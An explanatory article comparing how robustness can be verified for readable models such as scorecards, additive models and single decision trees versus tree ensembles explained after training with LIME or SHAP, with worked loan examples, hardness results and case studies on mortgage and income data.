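# Verifying robustness in interpretable models and in black-box models explained after training

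## Two ways to inspect a model, and what robustness means

Banks, hospitals and courts use statistical models to turn a person's record into a score or a decision. Interpretability research studies how people can understand what such a model does. Robustness research studies whether its outputs stay reliable when the record changes slightly, or when the model is used on people or in conditions unlike those in its training data. Advocates of simple models have claimed for years that a model whose structure a person can read is easier to check for robustness than one that has to be explained after training with a separate method. How far this holds depends on the kind of robustness, what counts as a check, and which model the simple one is compared with.

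### One loan, two models

In an invented example, a loan applicant uses 28% of her credit card limit, has not missed a payment in two years and earns 41,000 a year. One lender uses a scorecard, a table that awards points for each feature, and approves anyone with 100 points or more.

| Feature | Condition | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of card limit in use | under 30% | 45 |
| | 30% or more | 30 |
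| Missed payments in two years | none | 35 |
| | one or more | 10 |
| Yearly income | 40,000 or more | 30 |
| | under 40,000 | 22 |

She gets 110 points and the loan. A validator, whose job is to check the model independently of the team that made it, wants to know whether a small error in the application could have changed the result. Suppose the stated income may be off by 2,000 either way. The worst case is 39,000, which earns 22 points instead of 30 and leaves her with 102, still enough for approval. This one subtraction proves that she would be approved at every income in the range. Suppose the card figure may also be off by three percentage points. At 31% she loses another 15 points, ends at 87 and is refused. The scorecard is therefore not robust to that pair of errors, although being able to read it made this easy to find.

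A second lender uses a boosted ensemble, which adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The ensemble gives the same applicant a score of 0.90 against a cut-off of 0.85. The score comes with a report from SHAP, a widely used explanation method. The average applicant scores 0.70; card use adds 0.09, the payment record 0.08 and income 0.03, for a total of exactly 0.90. The report doesn't give the score the applicant would get if card use were 31%. The 0.09 is the share of the gap between 0.70 and 0.90 that SHAP assigns to card use at its present value, and any number of trees could have a threshold at 29% or 30%. The validator can rerun the ensemble at 31%, but that gives the result for only that one altered application. To cover every combination of the two errors, the validator needs a program that analyzes the trees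 themselves.

### Models and explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes an interpretable model as one "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. She also distinguishes two senses of "black box": a function too complicated for anyone to comprehend, and one that its owner keeps secret. A bank's own ensemble is a black box in the first sense even though the bank has all the code, so it needs a different remedy from a secret model.

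A small decision tree is readable because each input follows one path of threshold questions to one leaf. An additive model is readable because its score is a sum, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … , with one function per feature, so a person can plot each function. A scorecard is the simplest additive model. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns the one-feature functions by boosting, often with a few two-feature terms added. In a neural additive model (NAM), each function is a small neural network. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) adapts this form to regulated credit scoring. Tree ensembles and ordinary neural networks mix all the features repeatedly, and nobody can follow the result by eye.

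For black-box models, practitioners turn to post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains the model after training. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced one such method, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, runs the black-box model on each, and fits a linear model with a few features to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures the mismatch between g and the black box f, π is the closeness weighting, and Ω penalises complexity. The simple model g is called a surrogate, and its closeness to f is its fidelity. LIME uses only the outputs of f and needs no access to its structure. In the paper, explaining a forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 copies took under three seconds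 on a laptop.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which takes its rule for sharing out credit from cooperative game theory. SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes at each step. The size of a change can depend on which features came earlier, so SHAP averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. These averages, called Shapley values, always add up to the difference between the model's average output and its output for this applicant. Calculating them exactly takes a lot of computing time, so most implementations approximate them, often by treating the features as independent.

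A SHAP value measures how much a feature contributed to a particular score, not how sensitive the score is to that feature. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of feature j is its weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average, wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]). An applicant with exactly average income therefore gets a SHAP value of zero for income, even if the weight is large and her score would change quickly with her income.

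### Local robustness, monotonicity and stability

A model h is locally robust at an input x when no allowed change to x changes the model's decision. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) writes this as h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ within distance r of x, where distance is the largest change in any single feature. The set of allowed changes, called the perturbation set, is a box in which every feature may change by up to r at the same time. Other definitions limit the combined change across features, so a large change in one allows less change in the others.

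Somebody has to choose the set, preferably with real errors in mind. Rudin has an example in COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending and that needs more than 130 entries. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, she points out, more than half of all forms contain at least one. (With independent errors the share is about 73%.)

A model can be locally robust without being correct, since a model that refuses everybody is perfectly robust. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore also measure "astuteness", the probability that every point in the box gets the right label. A readable model is not necessarily robust either. They observe that a small change in the feature at the root of a decision tree can send an input into the other half of the tree, which is effectively a different model.

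A model is monotonic in a feature if raising that feature never moves the score in the wrong direction. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, define this as f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every positive δ, every value z of the feature and every setting x of the others. The condition covers all inputs, not just those in a neighbourhood of a given input. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, states that in credit scoring the condition must hold exactly and for every input, and that a model that breaks it is inadmissible however accurate it is.

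Wang and Gupta trained several models on 19,064 records to predict whether a law student would pass the bar exam from only undergraduate grades and the score on the law school admission test. At an admission test score of 15, the neural network rated a student with a grade average of 2.7 above one with 3.5. Boosted trees had similar faults, as did an additive model trained without constraints, which penalised some students for better grades. Accuracy on the test data did not reveal these faults, since all the models, including an additive one constrained to be monotone, scored between 94.8% and 95.0%. Anyone who plotted the unconstrained additive model's curve for grades could have seen it dip, but the model's readable form did not prevent the dip.

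Monotonicity and local robustness are also independent of each other. The invented scorecard above is monotone in all three features, but its score still drops 15 points at a card use of 30%.

People also call a model robust when it keeps working as the population or the economy changes. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, treat this as a matter of uncertainty, where the distribution of outcomes is unknown, rather than risk, where it is known. The training data may come from a distribution that differs from the future one in ways nobody can know beforehand.

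Tan's mortgage study trained models on loans from a boom and tested them on loans from the crisis, with a sevenfold swing in default rates. The features that the model learned from borrowers' payment histories were provably monotone by construction. Yet whether they raised or lowered accuracy in the crisis depended on the random seed of the training run. They reliably raised it only when Tan let two public macroeconomic series adjust how the model built them. The proof of monotonicity was valid throughout, but it had no bearing on whether the features improved accuracy.

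Local robustness and monotonicity are properties of a function, so one can prove that a model has them. Stability depends on what borrowers and employers will do next year. One can measure it on data from past upheavals, or bound the loss over a stated list of possible shifts, though the bound covers only the shifts on that list. Varshney and Alemzadeh classify this second approach as a safety reserve.

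### Testing and proof

Testing runs the model on some of the inputs in a set, while verification proves that a property holds for all of them. Testing every input can be impractical even for a modest model. With ten features and twenty possible values for each, the box around a single applicant contains about ten trillion combinations, and a computer that checked a million a second would need four months. A clever search can find an input that flips the decision much faster, and one such input proves that the model is not robust within the box, but failing to find one does not prove that it is.

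A verifier is a program that attempts the proof. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) let it return true, false or unknown. A verifier is sound if everything it certifies is true. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) calls a verifier complete if it always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. Szász and colleagues require only that a complete verifier return "true" for every true property. They point out that a program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete by this definition. Such a program is not sound, so its certificates are useless to a validator. A validator needs soundness more than completeness, because a sound but incomplete verifier at worst wastes time by answering "unknown".

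A verifier for the scorecard can have both properties with little computation, by adding up the worst points for each feature. For neural networks the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and almost nobody expects to find one. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though, and particular networks can be easy to verify. In practice, users choose between complete and incomplete verifiers. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes complete verifiers as hard to scale because their running time is exponential, and incomplete ones as too imprecise to certify many deep networks that may well be robust.

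### The argument for readable models

Rudin's argument against post-hoc explanation starts from fidelity. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere "would equal the original model", making the original unnecessary. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user does not know which ones.

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, and Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, concede that a completely faithful explanation usually requires the complete model. A proof that a surrogate is locally robust therefore applies only to the surrogate, and the black box may still change its decision at a point where the two disagree.

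Still, Rudin's statement that explanations "must be wrong" fits surrogates better than explanations in general, because a partial explanation can be entirely true. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* works with sufficient explanations, which are sets of input features that, if left unchanged, guarantee the network's prediction however the other features vary within the allowed changes. Such an explanation is true even though it leaves out most of what the network computes. Proving that a set is sufficient requires a verifier, which LIME and SHAP do not have.

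Varshney and Alemzadeh borrow the idea of inherently safe design from safety engineering. Such a design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, for example by building an airship without hydrogen rather than adding a device to stop the hydrogen igniting. They count interpretable models as inherently safe because people can examine such a model, find a function that captures a quirk of the data, and remove it. Post-hoc interpretation does not qualify, since the interpretation "is not the decision rule" that makes the predictions. They accept that some accuracy on standard measures may be lost by using interpretable models.

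They are mainly concerned with shifts in the data, and nobody can prove robustness to those. Their remedy is for a person to read the model and notice a problem. This is a real benefit, but it is far from a guarantee about every input in a box, and the analogy makes the two easy to confuse. Later papers repeat the claim in stronger or weaker forms. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) credits interpretable models with "lossless" explanations, *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) calls the instability of post-hoc explanations a structural result of approximation, and *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) argues that a transparent additive model makes conceptual soundness easier to verify. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that the safety argument had stayed qualitative and set out to compute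 how far a model can deviate from a trusted reference.

### The case for explaining afterwards, and an uneven comparison

The main advantage of post-hoc methods is that they work on any model. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted an explainer that would handle the best existing classifiers, many of which are not interpretable, as well as future ones. Lundberg and Lee say that the most accurate model for a large dataset is often an ensemble or a deep network, and LIME and SHAP can be applied to such models without modification. Rudin denies that accuracy requires such models when the data consist of meaningful features, as credit data do. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, add that post-hoc methods cannot harm a model's performance, can be used after the fact in a legal dispute, and suit industries such as banking, where reviewers examine a model once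 it is finished. They also pass on a warning that "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that needs to be verified.

Post-hoc explanations can catch faults. Ribeiro and colleagues had a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion, so its accuracy alone was a poor reason to deploy it.

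But this is debugging, and neither LIME nor SHAP was meant to prove that a decision survives all allowed changes, so the scorecard's advantage over a SHAP report at verification proves little. A fair comparison gives the black-box model its own verifier, one that works directly on the trees or the network rather than on explanations. Wei and colleagues cite several verifiers for tree ensembles, including methods that search for the smallest change that can flip a decision. Verifiers for neural networks have their own international competition, whose results appear in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

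An algorithm can sometimes verify a model whose structure people can't understand. Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can comprehend a linear model in which thousands of features matter, yet a computer can immediately find its worst case over a box by adding up the worst value of each term. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) checks small neural networks, with one layer of ten neurons, that detect anomalies in a space application. Their weights tell a person little, but Marabou, a general-purpose network verifier, reached a definite answer every time at that size. The relevant comparison with the scorecard's single subtraction is therefore how large a black-box model can grow before its verifier starts returning "unknown".

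## Verifying scorecards, additive models and single decision trees

Scorecards, other additive models and small decision trees have sound and complete verifiers that usually run in a small fraction of a second. The verifiers are fast because of how these models combine features, but only if the perturbation set is also simple.

### A single decision tree

A decision tree divides all possible inputs into boxes, one for each leaf. For example, a hypothetical tree for loan applications first splits on utilisation, the share of the card limit in use, and then splits each side once more.

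| Leaf | Utilisation | Second condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | below 30% | at most one missed payment | approve |
| B | below 30% | two or more missed payments | refuse |
| C | 30% or more | account older than 7 years | approve |
| D | 30% or more | account of 7 years or less | refuse |

An applicant with 28% utilisation, no missed payments and an eight-year-old account falls into leaf A. Suppose her utilisation could be off by 5 percentage points and her account age by 2 years. Her true utilisation is then between 23% and 33% and her account age between 6 and 10 years, so she could also belong in leaf C or D. Leaf D means refusal, so the approval is not robust. Changing only her utilisation to 33% moves her to leaf C, and changing only her account age to 6 years leaves her in leaf A. Both leaves mean approval, so a validator who varied one feature at a time would have missed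 the problem.

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) describes the general method in two steps. The first step annotates every node with the box of inputs that can reach it. The root's box allows every value of every feature. At a split on feature f with threshold v, the left child gets its parent's box with the upper limit for f lowered to v, and the right child gets the same box with the lower limit for f raised to v. This continues down to the leaves and has to be done only once per tree.

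The second step takes a particular applicant and, for each leaf with a different decision, finds the smallest change that would move her into that leaf's box. A feature already within the box's interval needs no change, and any other feature moves to the nearer end of its interval. If the perturbation set allows these changes for any such leaf, the changed application is a counterexample. If it allows them for none, the decision is robust, because every input that would get a different decision lies in one of these boxes.

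For a tree with n nodes and d features, the running time is O(nd), so the work grows at most in proportion to n times d. Each node gets a box with d intervals, and each leaf then takes d comparisons. A tree with 63 nodes, 32 of them leaves, and 20 features needs 1,260 stored intervals and at most 640 comparisons per applicant. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had already given an O(nd) algorithm for boxes in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*. They point out that O(n) is enough if the program computes the distances while it walks down the tree, because a child's box differs from its parent's in only one interval.

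The method also gives the exact distance to the nearest different decision. In the example, the smallest change that leads to leaf D is raising utilisation by 2 points and lowering the account age by 1 year. A validator can report this margin without first choosing an error size.

The O(nd) bound still holds when the features share a budget. *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows this for all the usual ways of adding up changes across features. The point of a box that is nearest in each feature separately is also the nearest overall, so the program only has to total the changes needed to reach each leaf and compare the total with the budget.

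All of this works equally well on a tree too large for anyone to read. Verifying a tree with 20,000 nodes and 50 features takes about a million elementary steps, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

### Additive models under a box

One could rewrite a scorecard as a tree and verify the tree, but with ten features and three rows each, it might need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 leaves. A much shorter method exists. In this second invented scorecard, the lender approves anyone with at least 60 points.

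| Feature | Condition | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | below 30% | 40 |
| | 30% to 60% | 15 |
| | above 60% | −20 |
| Missed payments | none | 50 |
| | one | 10 |
| | two or more | −40 |
| Account age | above 7 years | 25 |
| | 2 to 7 years | 10 |
| | below 2 years | −10 |

The same applicant, with 28% utilisation, no missed payments and an account age of 8 years, has 40 + 50 + 25 = 115 points. With the same possible errors as before, her utilisation may cross 30% and earn 15 points instead of 40, and her account age may drop to 6 years and earn 10 instead of 25. The worst case is 15 + 50 + 10 = 75, so every application in the box leads to approval. If the record may also omit one missed payment, the 50 points for no missed payments can fall to 10, the worst case becomes 35, and the approval is no longer robust.

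Nobody had to try the features in combination here. In general, for a score made of one-feature functions f₁, f₂ and so on, and a box B that allows feature j the interval Bⱼ,

min over x′ in B of Σⱼ fⱼ(x′ⱼ) = Σⱼ ( min over x′ⱼ in Bⱼ of fⱼ(x′ⱼ) ).

The search for the worst application separates into one small search per feature, because within the box each feature can take its worst value regardless of the others, and no term of the score depends on more than one feature.

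*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses this separation to verify boosted stumps. A stump is a tree with a single split, so it compares one feature with one threshold. The stumps that use the same feature add up to a step function of that feature, which is also what a block of rows in a scorecard is. Finding the exact worst case for T stumps takes O(T log T) time, most of it for sorting the thresholds. The program then checks each flat piece of each step function that the box can reach.

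Other additive models differ only in how much computation the one-feature searches take. Wei and colleagues go through the common cases. For a linear function, the search checks the two ends of the interval; for a categorical feature, it checks each category; and for an EBM's function, it checks each step. For a curve built from splines, which are smooth pieces joined end to end, the computation grows with the number of joins. If the networks in a NAM use the common ReLU units, each curve consists of straight segments, so its lowest point is at a kink or at an end of the interval. Many additive models convert the sum into a probability with an increasing function, but this doesn't affect the search because the lowest sum also gives the lowest probability.

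Finding the exact worst case for each person also gives the exact robust accuracy for a whole test set, which is the share of people whom the model classifies correctly everywhere in their boxes. Wei and colleagues calculated it for EBMs on the Adult Income data, where the task is predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. They varied the number of bins, the intervals into which an EBM cuts each continuous feature. Ordinary accuracy rose from 85.8% with 4 bins to about 87% with 32 or more. All these models were easy to verify, but their robust accuracy, for boxes reaching a tenth of a standard deviation either way, fell as the bins became finer.

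### When features share a budget

A box allows every feature to take its worst value at once, which can be too pessimistic. Someone who wants to game a scorecard has limited money and time, and a clerk who mistypes one entry has probably not mistyped all of them. A shared budget avoids this problem, but it removes the first of the two conditions for separation, because the budget may not allow every feature to take its worst value.

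Suppose moving the applicant's utilisation across 30% takes 2 units of effort or error, bringing her account age down to 7 years takes 3, and adding a missed payment takes 4. These changes lower her score by 25, 15 and 40 points. All the larger drops in score, such as the one for utilisation above 60%, require more than 10 units.

| Changes | Cost | Points lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 2 | 25 | 90 |
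| Account age | 3 | 15 | 100 |
| Missed payment | 4 | 40 | 75 |
| Utilisation and account age | 5 | 40 | 75 |
| Utilisation and missed payment | 6 | 65 | 50 |
| Account age and missed payment | 7 | 55 | 60 |
| All three | 9 | 80 | 35 |

With a budget of 5, the lowest possible score is 75, so the approval is safe. A budget of 6 allows both the utilisation change and the missed payment, which together overturn the approval.

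This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit. Here the weights are the costs and the values are the lost points. Taking the items with the most value per unit of weight first can fail to find the best set. With a budget of 4, this method would select utilisation, at 12.5 points per unit, for a loss of 25 points, and could not use the remaining 2 units to remove any more. Selecting the missed payment instead would use all 4 units and remove 40 points. A verifier that relied on this method would be unsound, since it could certify an approval that a better selection overturns.

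Three changes make only eight selections, counting the empty one, but thirty make more than a billion, and there is probably no method that is fast in every case. Wang and colleagues proved in 2020 that exact verification of a sum of stumps is NP-complete whenever the budget limits a p-norm of the changes, (Σ|δⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p), for any p above zero and below infinity. With p = 1 the norm adds the changes up, with p = 2 it is the ordinary straight-line distance, and as p goes to infinity it turns into the box. (An NP-complete problem is NP-hard, and a proposed solution to it is quick to check.)

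*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) gives a matching theorem for boosted trees whose thresholds on the same feature are far apart from one tree to another, a restriction designed to make verification easy. Verifying such an ensemble takes time proportional to its size under a box, but is NP-hard under a p-norm budget for p = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The proof for p = 1 needs only one single-split tree per feature, which is a scorecard with two rows for each feature, so the theorem also covers additive models.

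The proof starts from the subset-sum problem, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to exactly a given target. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11, the scorecard has one feature for each number. Each feature starts at ¼ and earns no points until it reaches its number, when it earns that many points. The decision flips at 11 points, and the budget for the total change is also 11. Raising the first and third features uses 2.75 + 7.75 = 10.5 of the budget and earns 3 + 8 = 11 points, so the decision flips. If the target and the budget are both 10 instead, the decision is robust, because raising the features for 3 and 8 exceeds the budget, raising those for 5 and 8 exceeds it further, and raising those for 3 and 5 earns only 8 points. The starting values are small enough that the decision can flip only when some selection adds up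 to exactly the target. A fast verifier for all such scorecards would therefore solve every subset-sum problem fast.

The difficulty comes from the steps, not from the additive form alone. A linear score is also additive, but with p = 1 its worst case simply uses the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight. With steps, changing a feature has no effect on the score until the change reaches a threshold, so finding the worst case means choosing which features to move that far and which to leave alone. The steps that make a scorecard convenient to read and to print on a card also make it harder to verify.

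A scorecard is easy to verify when the limit is on the number of changed features (p = 0). Wang and colleagues rank the features by how many points each could lose and take the largest losses until they reach the permitted number of changes. In the example, the worst score is 75 if at most one of the three errors has occurred and 50 if up to two have. The hardness proof by Calzavara and colleagues for p = 0 requires deeper trees, where reaching one leaf can require changing several features at once. A limit on the number of wrong entries is probably the most natural way to describe typing errors, so the hardness theorems affect lenders less than one might fear.

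A model that is easy to verify may still not be robust. Wang and colleagues verified models of 20 stumps while letting any one feature take any value. No test case in a diabetes dataset was both correctly classified and robust, compared with about 4% in a breast cancer dataset and 95.5% in a task of telling handwritten ones from fives. The last figure is presumably high because one pixel out of 784 seldom affects the classification much. All these models had been trained to be robust to small changes in every feature at once, but on the two medical datasets this training gave almost no protection against one large change.

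### Why small cases remain solvable

Credit scorecards are small enough for the standard remedy, dynamic programming, which adds the features one at a time and solves the problem for every smaller budget first. In the example, changing utilisation alone can remove 0 points with a budget below 2 and 25 points with a budget of 2 or more. Once account age can also change, a budget of 5 or 6 can remove 40 points. After the missed payment is added, the table entry for a budget of 6 is the larger of 40, the loss without changing the missed payment, and 65, the loss with it. The 65 is 40 points for the missed payment plus the 25 that the remaining 2 units could already remove. For 30 features and a budget of 100 units, the table has roughly 3,000 entries, compared with a billion possible selections of features.

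The table's size depends on the budget in whole units, so it grows quickly when costs have many decimals. Calzavara and colleagues, who use the same idea, multiply all the costs by a power of ten to get whole numbers. If the table becomes too large, they round the costs down and the budget up. The verifier may then wrongly flag a robust decision, but it never certifies one that isn't robust.

Wang and colleagues measured how much the hardness theorem matters in practice. On five datasets, with 20 stumps per model and p = 1, an exact solver that can take exponential time in the worst case needed between 0.017 and 0.11 seconds per case on an ordinary computer. A rounded dynamic program was 40 to 120 times faster, and the share of cases it failed to certify was at most 0.1 percentage points higher. The theorem therefore has almost no effect on the time needed to validate a model the size of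 a typical scorecard. It would start to matter for additive models with hundreds of features and finely graded costs.

### Two-feature terms

EBMs often include some two-feature terms, which violate the second condition for separation. Suppose the scorecard above also deducts 10 points when utilisation is 30% or more and the account is at most 7 years old, and another 10 when utilisation is below 30% and there are no missed payments (too little borrowing to judge by). The errors are again 5 percentage points of utilisation and 2 years of account age. Taking the worst value of each term separately gives 15 + 50 + 10 − 10 − 10 = 55, which would mean refusal. But the two deductions can't both apply, because one requires utilisation of at least 30% and the other requires it to be below 30%. The true worst case is 65, with utilisation at 30% or more and an account at most 7 years old, so the approval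 is robust.

Adding up the separate worst cases is still sound, because the real score can't be lower than that sum. But it isn't complete, so a verifier that works this way has to return "unknown" for the example. It can get the exact answer by fixing the feature that the two terms share. With utilisation fixed on one side of 30%, the remaining features can be treated separately again, and the same holds on the other side, so two ordinary searches are enough. Each further feature that has to be fixed multiplies the number of searches. That is manageable for a few pairs but may not be for an EBM with many overlapping pairs.

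With two-feature terms, finding the lowest score is NP-hard in general, even when the allowed inputs form a box. Any graph can be turned into such a model by giving each node a feature with two bins and deducting one point for every edge whose ends fall into different bins. Finding the lowest score then means splitting the nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them, which is the NP-hard maximum-cut problem. Verifying an EBM with many pairs is therefore much like verifying a tree ensemble, though people can still read each pair as a heat map. Wei and colleagues switched two-feature terms off in their experiments, so their exact results apply to purely additive EBMs.

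### Comparing a model with a trusted one

Local robustness covers the surroundings of one applicant at a time. A validator may also want to know where, among all the inputs a new model could ever receive, it behaves most unlike a model that people already trust. Wei and colleagues call this largest difference the maximum deviation,

max over x in C of D( f(x), f₀(x) ),

where f is the new model, f₀ is the reference model, D measures how far apart two outputs are, and C is the certification set. In their experiments D is the absolute difference between two predicted probabilities. Local robustness is roughly the special case in which the reference is a constant and C is a small region around one input.

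The certification set should contain every input the model could receive, however improbable, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. It can also extend beyond the training data, for example to women when all the training data came from men. The reference can be an established formula such as the FICO credit score, an interpretable model that experts have examined, or a model with a long track record. Wei and colleagues compare this last case to American regulation of medical devices, under which a manufacturer can show that a changed device is substantially equivalent to an approved one.

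Wei and colleagues see a large deviation as a possible reason to investigate rather than as a fault in the new model, which may have picked up a useful pattern that the old one lacks. They think it would be too simple to select models by minimising the deviation. To investigate, the validator needs to know the input at which the deviation occurs at least as much as its size.

Their first proposition covers the case where f and f₀ are both decision trees. Wherever a leaf of f overlaps a leaf of f₀, both outputs are constant, so the deviation is constant too. The maximum deviation over the certification set is the largest of these values, and two trees with eight leaves each have at most 64 overlaps to check.

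The second proposition covers an additive f and a reference that is constant on some region, as a tree is on each of its leaves. The deviation grows as f moves away from that constant in either direction, so only the highest and lowest sums f reaches there matter. If the region is a box, the one-feature searches described above find both. An eight-leaf reference tree therefore requires solving 16 problems, a maximum and a minimum for each leaf. When both models are additive, so is their difference, and two problems are enough, provided that D depends only on the difference between the two sums. For models that predict probabilities, this means measuring the deviation in log-odds, the scale on which the terms add up.

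The third result is for functions without such structure, where a program has to search for the maximum by trying inputs. Wei and colleagues call a function interpretable if one can easily divide the certification set into a few pieces on each of which the function changes at a limited rate. Trees qualify, with their leaves as the pieces, and so do linear models, with a single piece. Wei and colleagues bound the gap between the true maximum and the best value found after q tries. If both models are black boxes, the gap shrinks like (ln q / q)^(1/(υ+2)), where υ is larger when more of the certification set has values close to the maximum. If both are interpretable, it shrinks like (π/q)^(β/(d+2β)), where d is the number of features, β describes the smoothness on the pieces, and π is the number of overlapping pieces. The supporting proposition shows that the difference between two interpretable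 functions is smooth on the overlaps.

The second bound is tighter when υ is much larger than d/β, which Wei and colleagues consider possible for black boxes. It is still weak when there are many features. With d = 20 and β = 1, the exponent is 1/22, so halving the bound takes about four million times as many tries. Both bounds leave out a constant factor, so they describe how a search improves but don't certify any particular maximum. There is no gain if only one of the two models is interpretable in this sense. The definition of interpretability is based on smoothness, not on whether people can understand the model. Wei and colleagues say the analysis would also apply to Lipschitz neural networks. The design of these networks limits how fast their output can change, but people can't read them.

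#### Mortgage approvals

The main case study uses American mortgage applications from 2018, about 93% of which were approved. In the scenario, experts have accepted a decision tree with eight leaves and are considering replacing it with an EBM. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on approved and on denied applications, is 70.9% for the tree and about 72% for the EBM. The certification set consists of boxes around the applicants in the test data, and the researchers widened these boxes step by step.

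At every width, the EBM's predicted probability of approval exceeded the tree's by the most for applicants whose debt payments took up more than 52% of their income. The tree's prediction is low for all of them. The applicants with the largest gap had also asked for a preapproval, which greatly raises the EBM's prediction. Wei and colleagues suggest that an expert might prefer the tree's prediction and reject such risky applicants whether or not they had asked for a preapproval.

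For all but the widest boxes, the largest difference in the other direction came from a leaf where the tree gives everyone a probability of 0.652. Among the actual test applicants, the difference was largest for someone with an income of $77,000 who wanted to borrow 95% of the price of a $415,000 property. Once the boxes were wide enough, it was largest for someone with an income of at most $28,500 and debt payments at 52% of income, who wanted to borrow the full value of a $120,000 property or slightly more. The EBM's low probability for such a person is sensible, and an expert might conclude that the trusted tree is the model that needs work.

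For the additive models, the maximum deviation was larger over the boxes than over the test applicants, so checking only the test data would have understated how far the EBM can depart from the tree. The maximum over the boxes rose sharply once they were wide enough for categorical features to switch to any other value. Because the code is proprietary, an outsider would have to rebuild the study to check these results.

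#### A dip in the capital-loss curve

On the Adult Income data, the search found what looks like a real flaw. The reference was again a tree with eight leaves, and the new model was an EBM with 8 bins. In the region where the two models usually differed most, narrow boxes put the maximum difference at capital losses close to zero. With box widths of 0.8 standard deviations or more, the maximum was always at capital losses between 1,598 and 1,759. The EBM's curve for capital losses drops suddenly over exactly this range. People who report capital losses usually have high incomes, so there is no obvious reason for the predicted chance of a high income to drop there and recover just above.

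Wei and colleagues call the dip a potential artefact that deserves investigation. Someone who plotted the curve could also have noticed it, much as a plot would have exposed the dip in Wang and Gupta's law-school model. The search found it without anyone inspecting plots. Because the score is a sum, the search could also rank the features by their share of the deviation, and capital loss ranked first.

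The same table of results also shows a weakness of boxes. Some of the inputs at the maximum are only odd, such as a working week of one hour. Others prove impossible when features beyond the six most influential are examined, because a box lets sex and family role vary independently and so includes women whose family role is husband. The maximum deviation can therefore be larger than any real person could produce, and someone who knows the data has to look at the input behind it before acting on the number.

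## Tree ensembles and training restrictions that make verification easier

A random forest or boosted ensemble consists of decision trees. A program can verify any single tree in one pass through its leaves, but verifying the whole ensemble is NP-hard, even if each tree is small. Researchers have developed faster verifiers for ordinary ensembles and training methods that restrict ensembles so that they are easy to verify, though the restrictions don't make the ensembles easier for a person to read.

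### Why results for single trees don't add up

Calzavara and colleagues illustrate the problem with three trees that decide by majority vote. An input has the value 11 on some feature, and an error may move it anywhere from 9 to 13. The first tree splits this feature at 10, the second at 12 and the third at 17. All three classify the input correctly at 11.

| Value | First tree | Second tree | Third tree | Majority |
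|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 10 | wrong | right | right | right |
| above 10, up to 12 | right | right | right | right |
| above 12, up to 13 | right | wrong | right | right |

The ensemble is robust, even though two of its three trees are not when checked one by one. Both would have to fail on the same input to overturn the vote. The first fails only if the value drops to 10 or below, and the second only if it rises above 12, so no single value makes both fail.

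Adding up single-tree results is still sound. If the trees that can fail are too few to overturn the vote, the decision is safe. The method isn't complete, because the trees' separate worst cases may require contradictory inputs, so a safe decision can go unverified. Adding up the worst values of overlapping two-feature terms is incomplete for the same reason. The more trees an ensemble has, the more such contradictions the sum can contain.

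Boosted stumps avoid the problem because all the stumps on one feature merge into a single step function, in which 10 and 12 are two steps. A tree that tests two or more features can't be written as a function of one feature.

### How hard the problem is

Chen and colleagues credit the basic hardness result to Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, who proved in 2016 that verification is NP-complete for general tree ensembles. Unlike the hardness results for scorecards, this one also covers boxes. Under a box, verification is easy for stumps, which have depth 1, but becomes hard at depth 2, because a depth-2 tree can represent a two-feature term with two bins per feature, which is all that the maximum-cut construction for EBMs requires.

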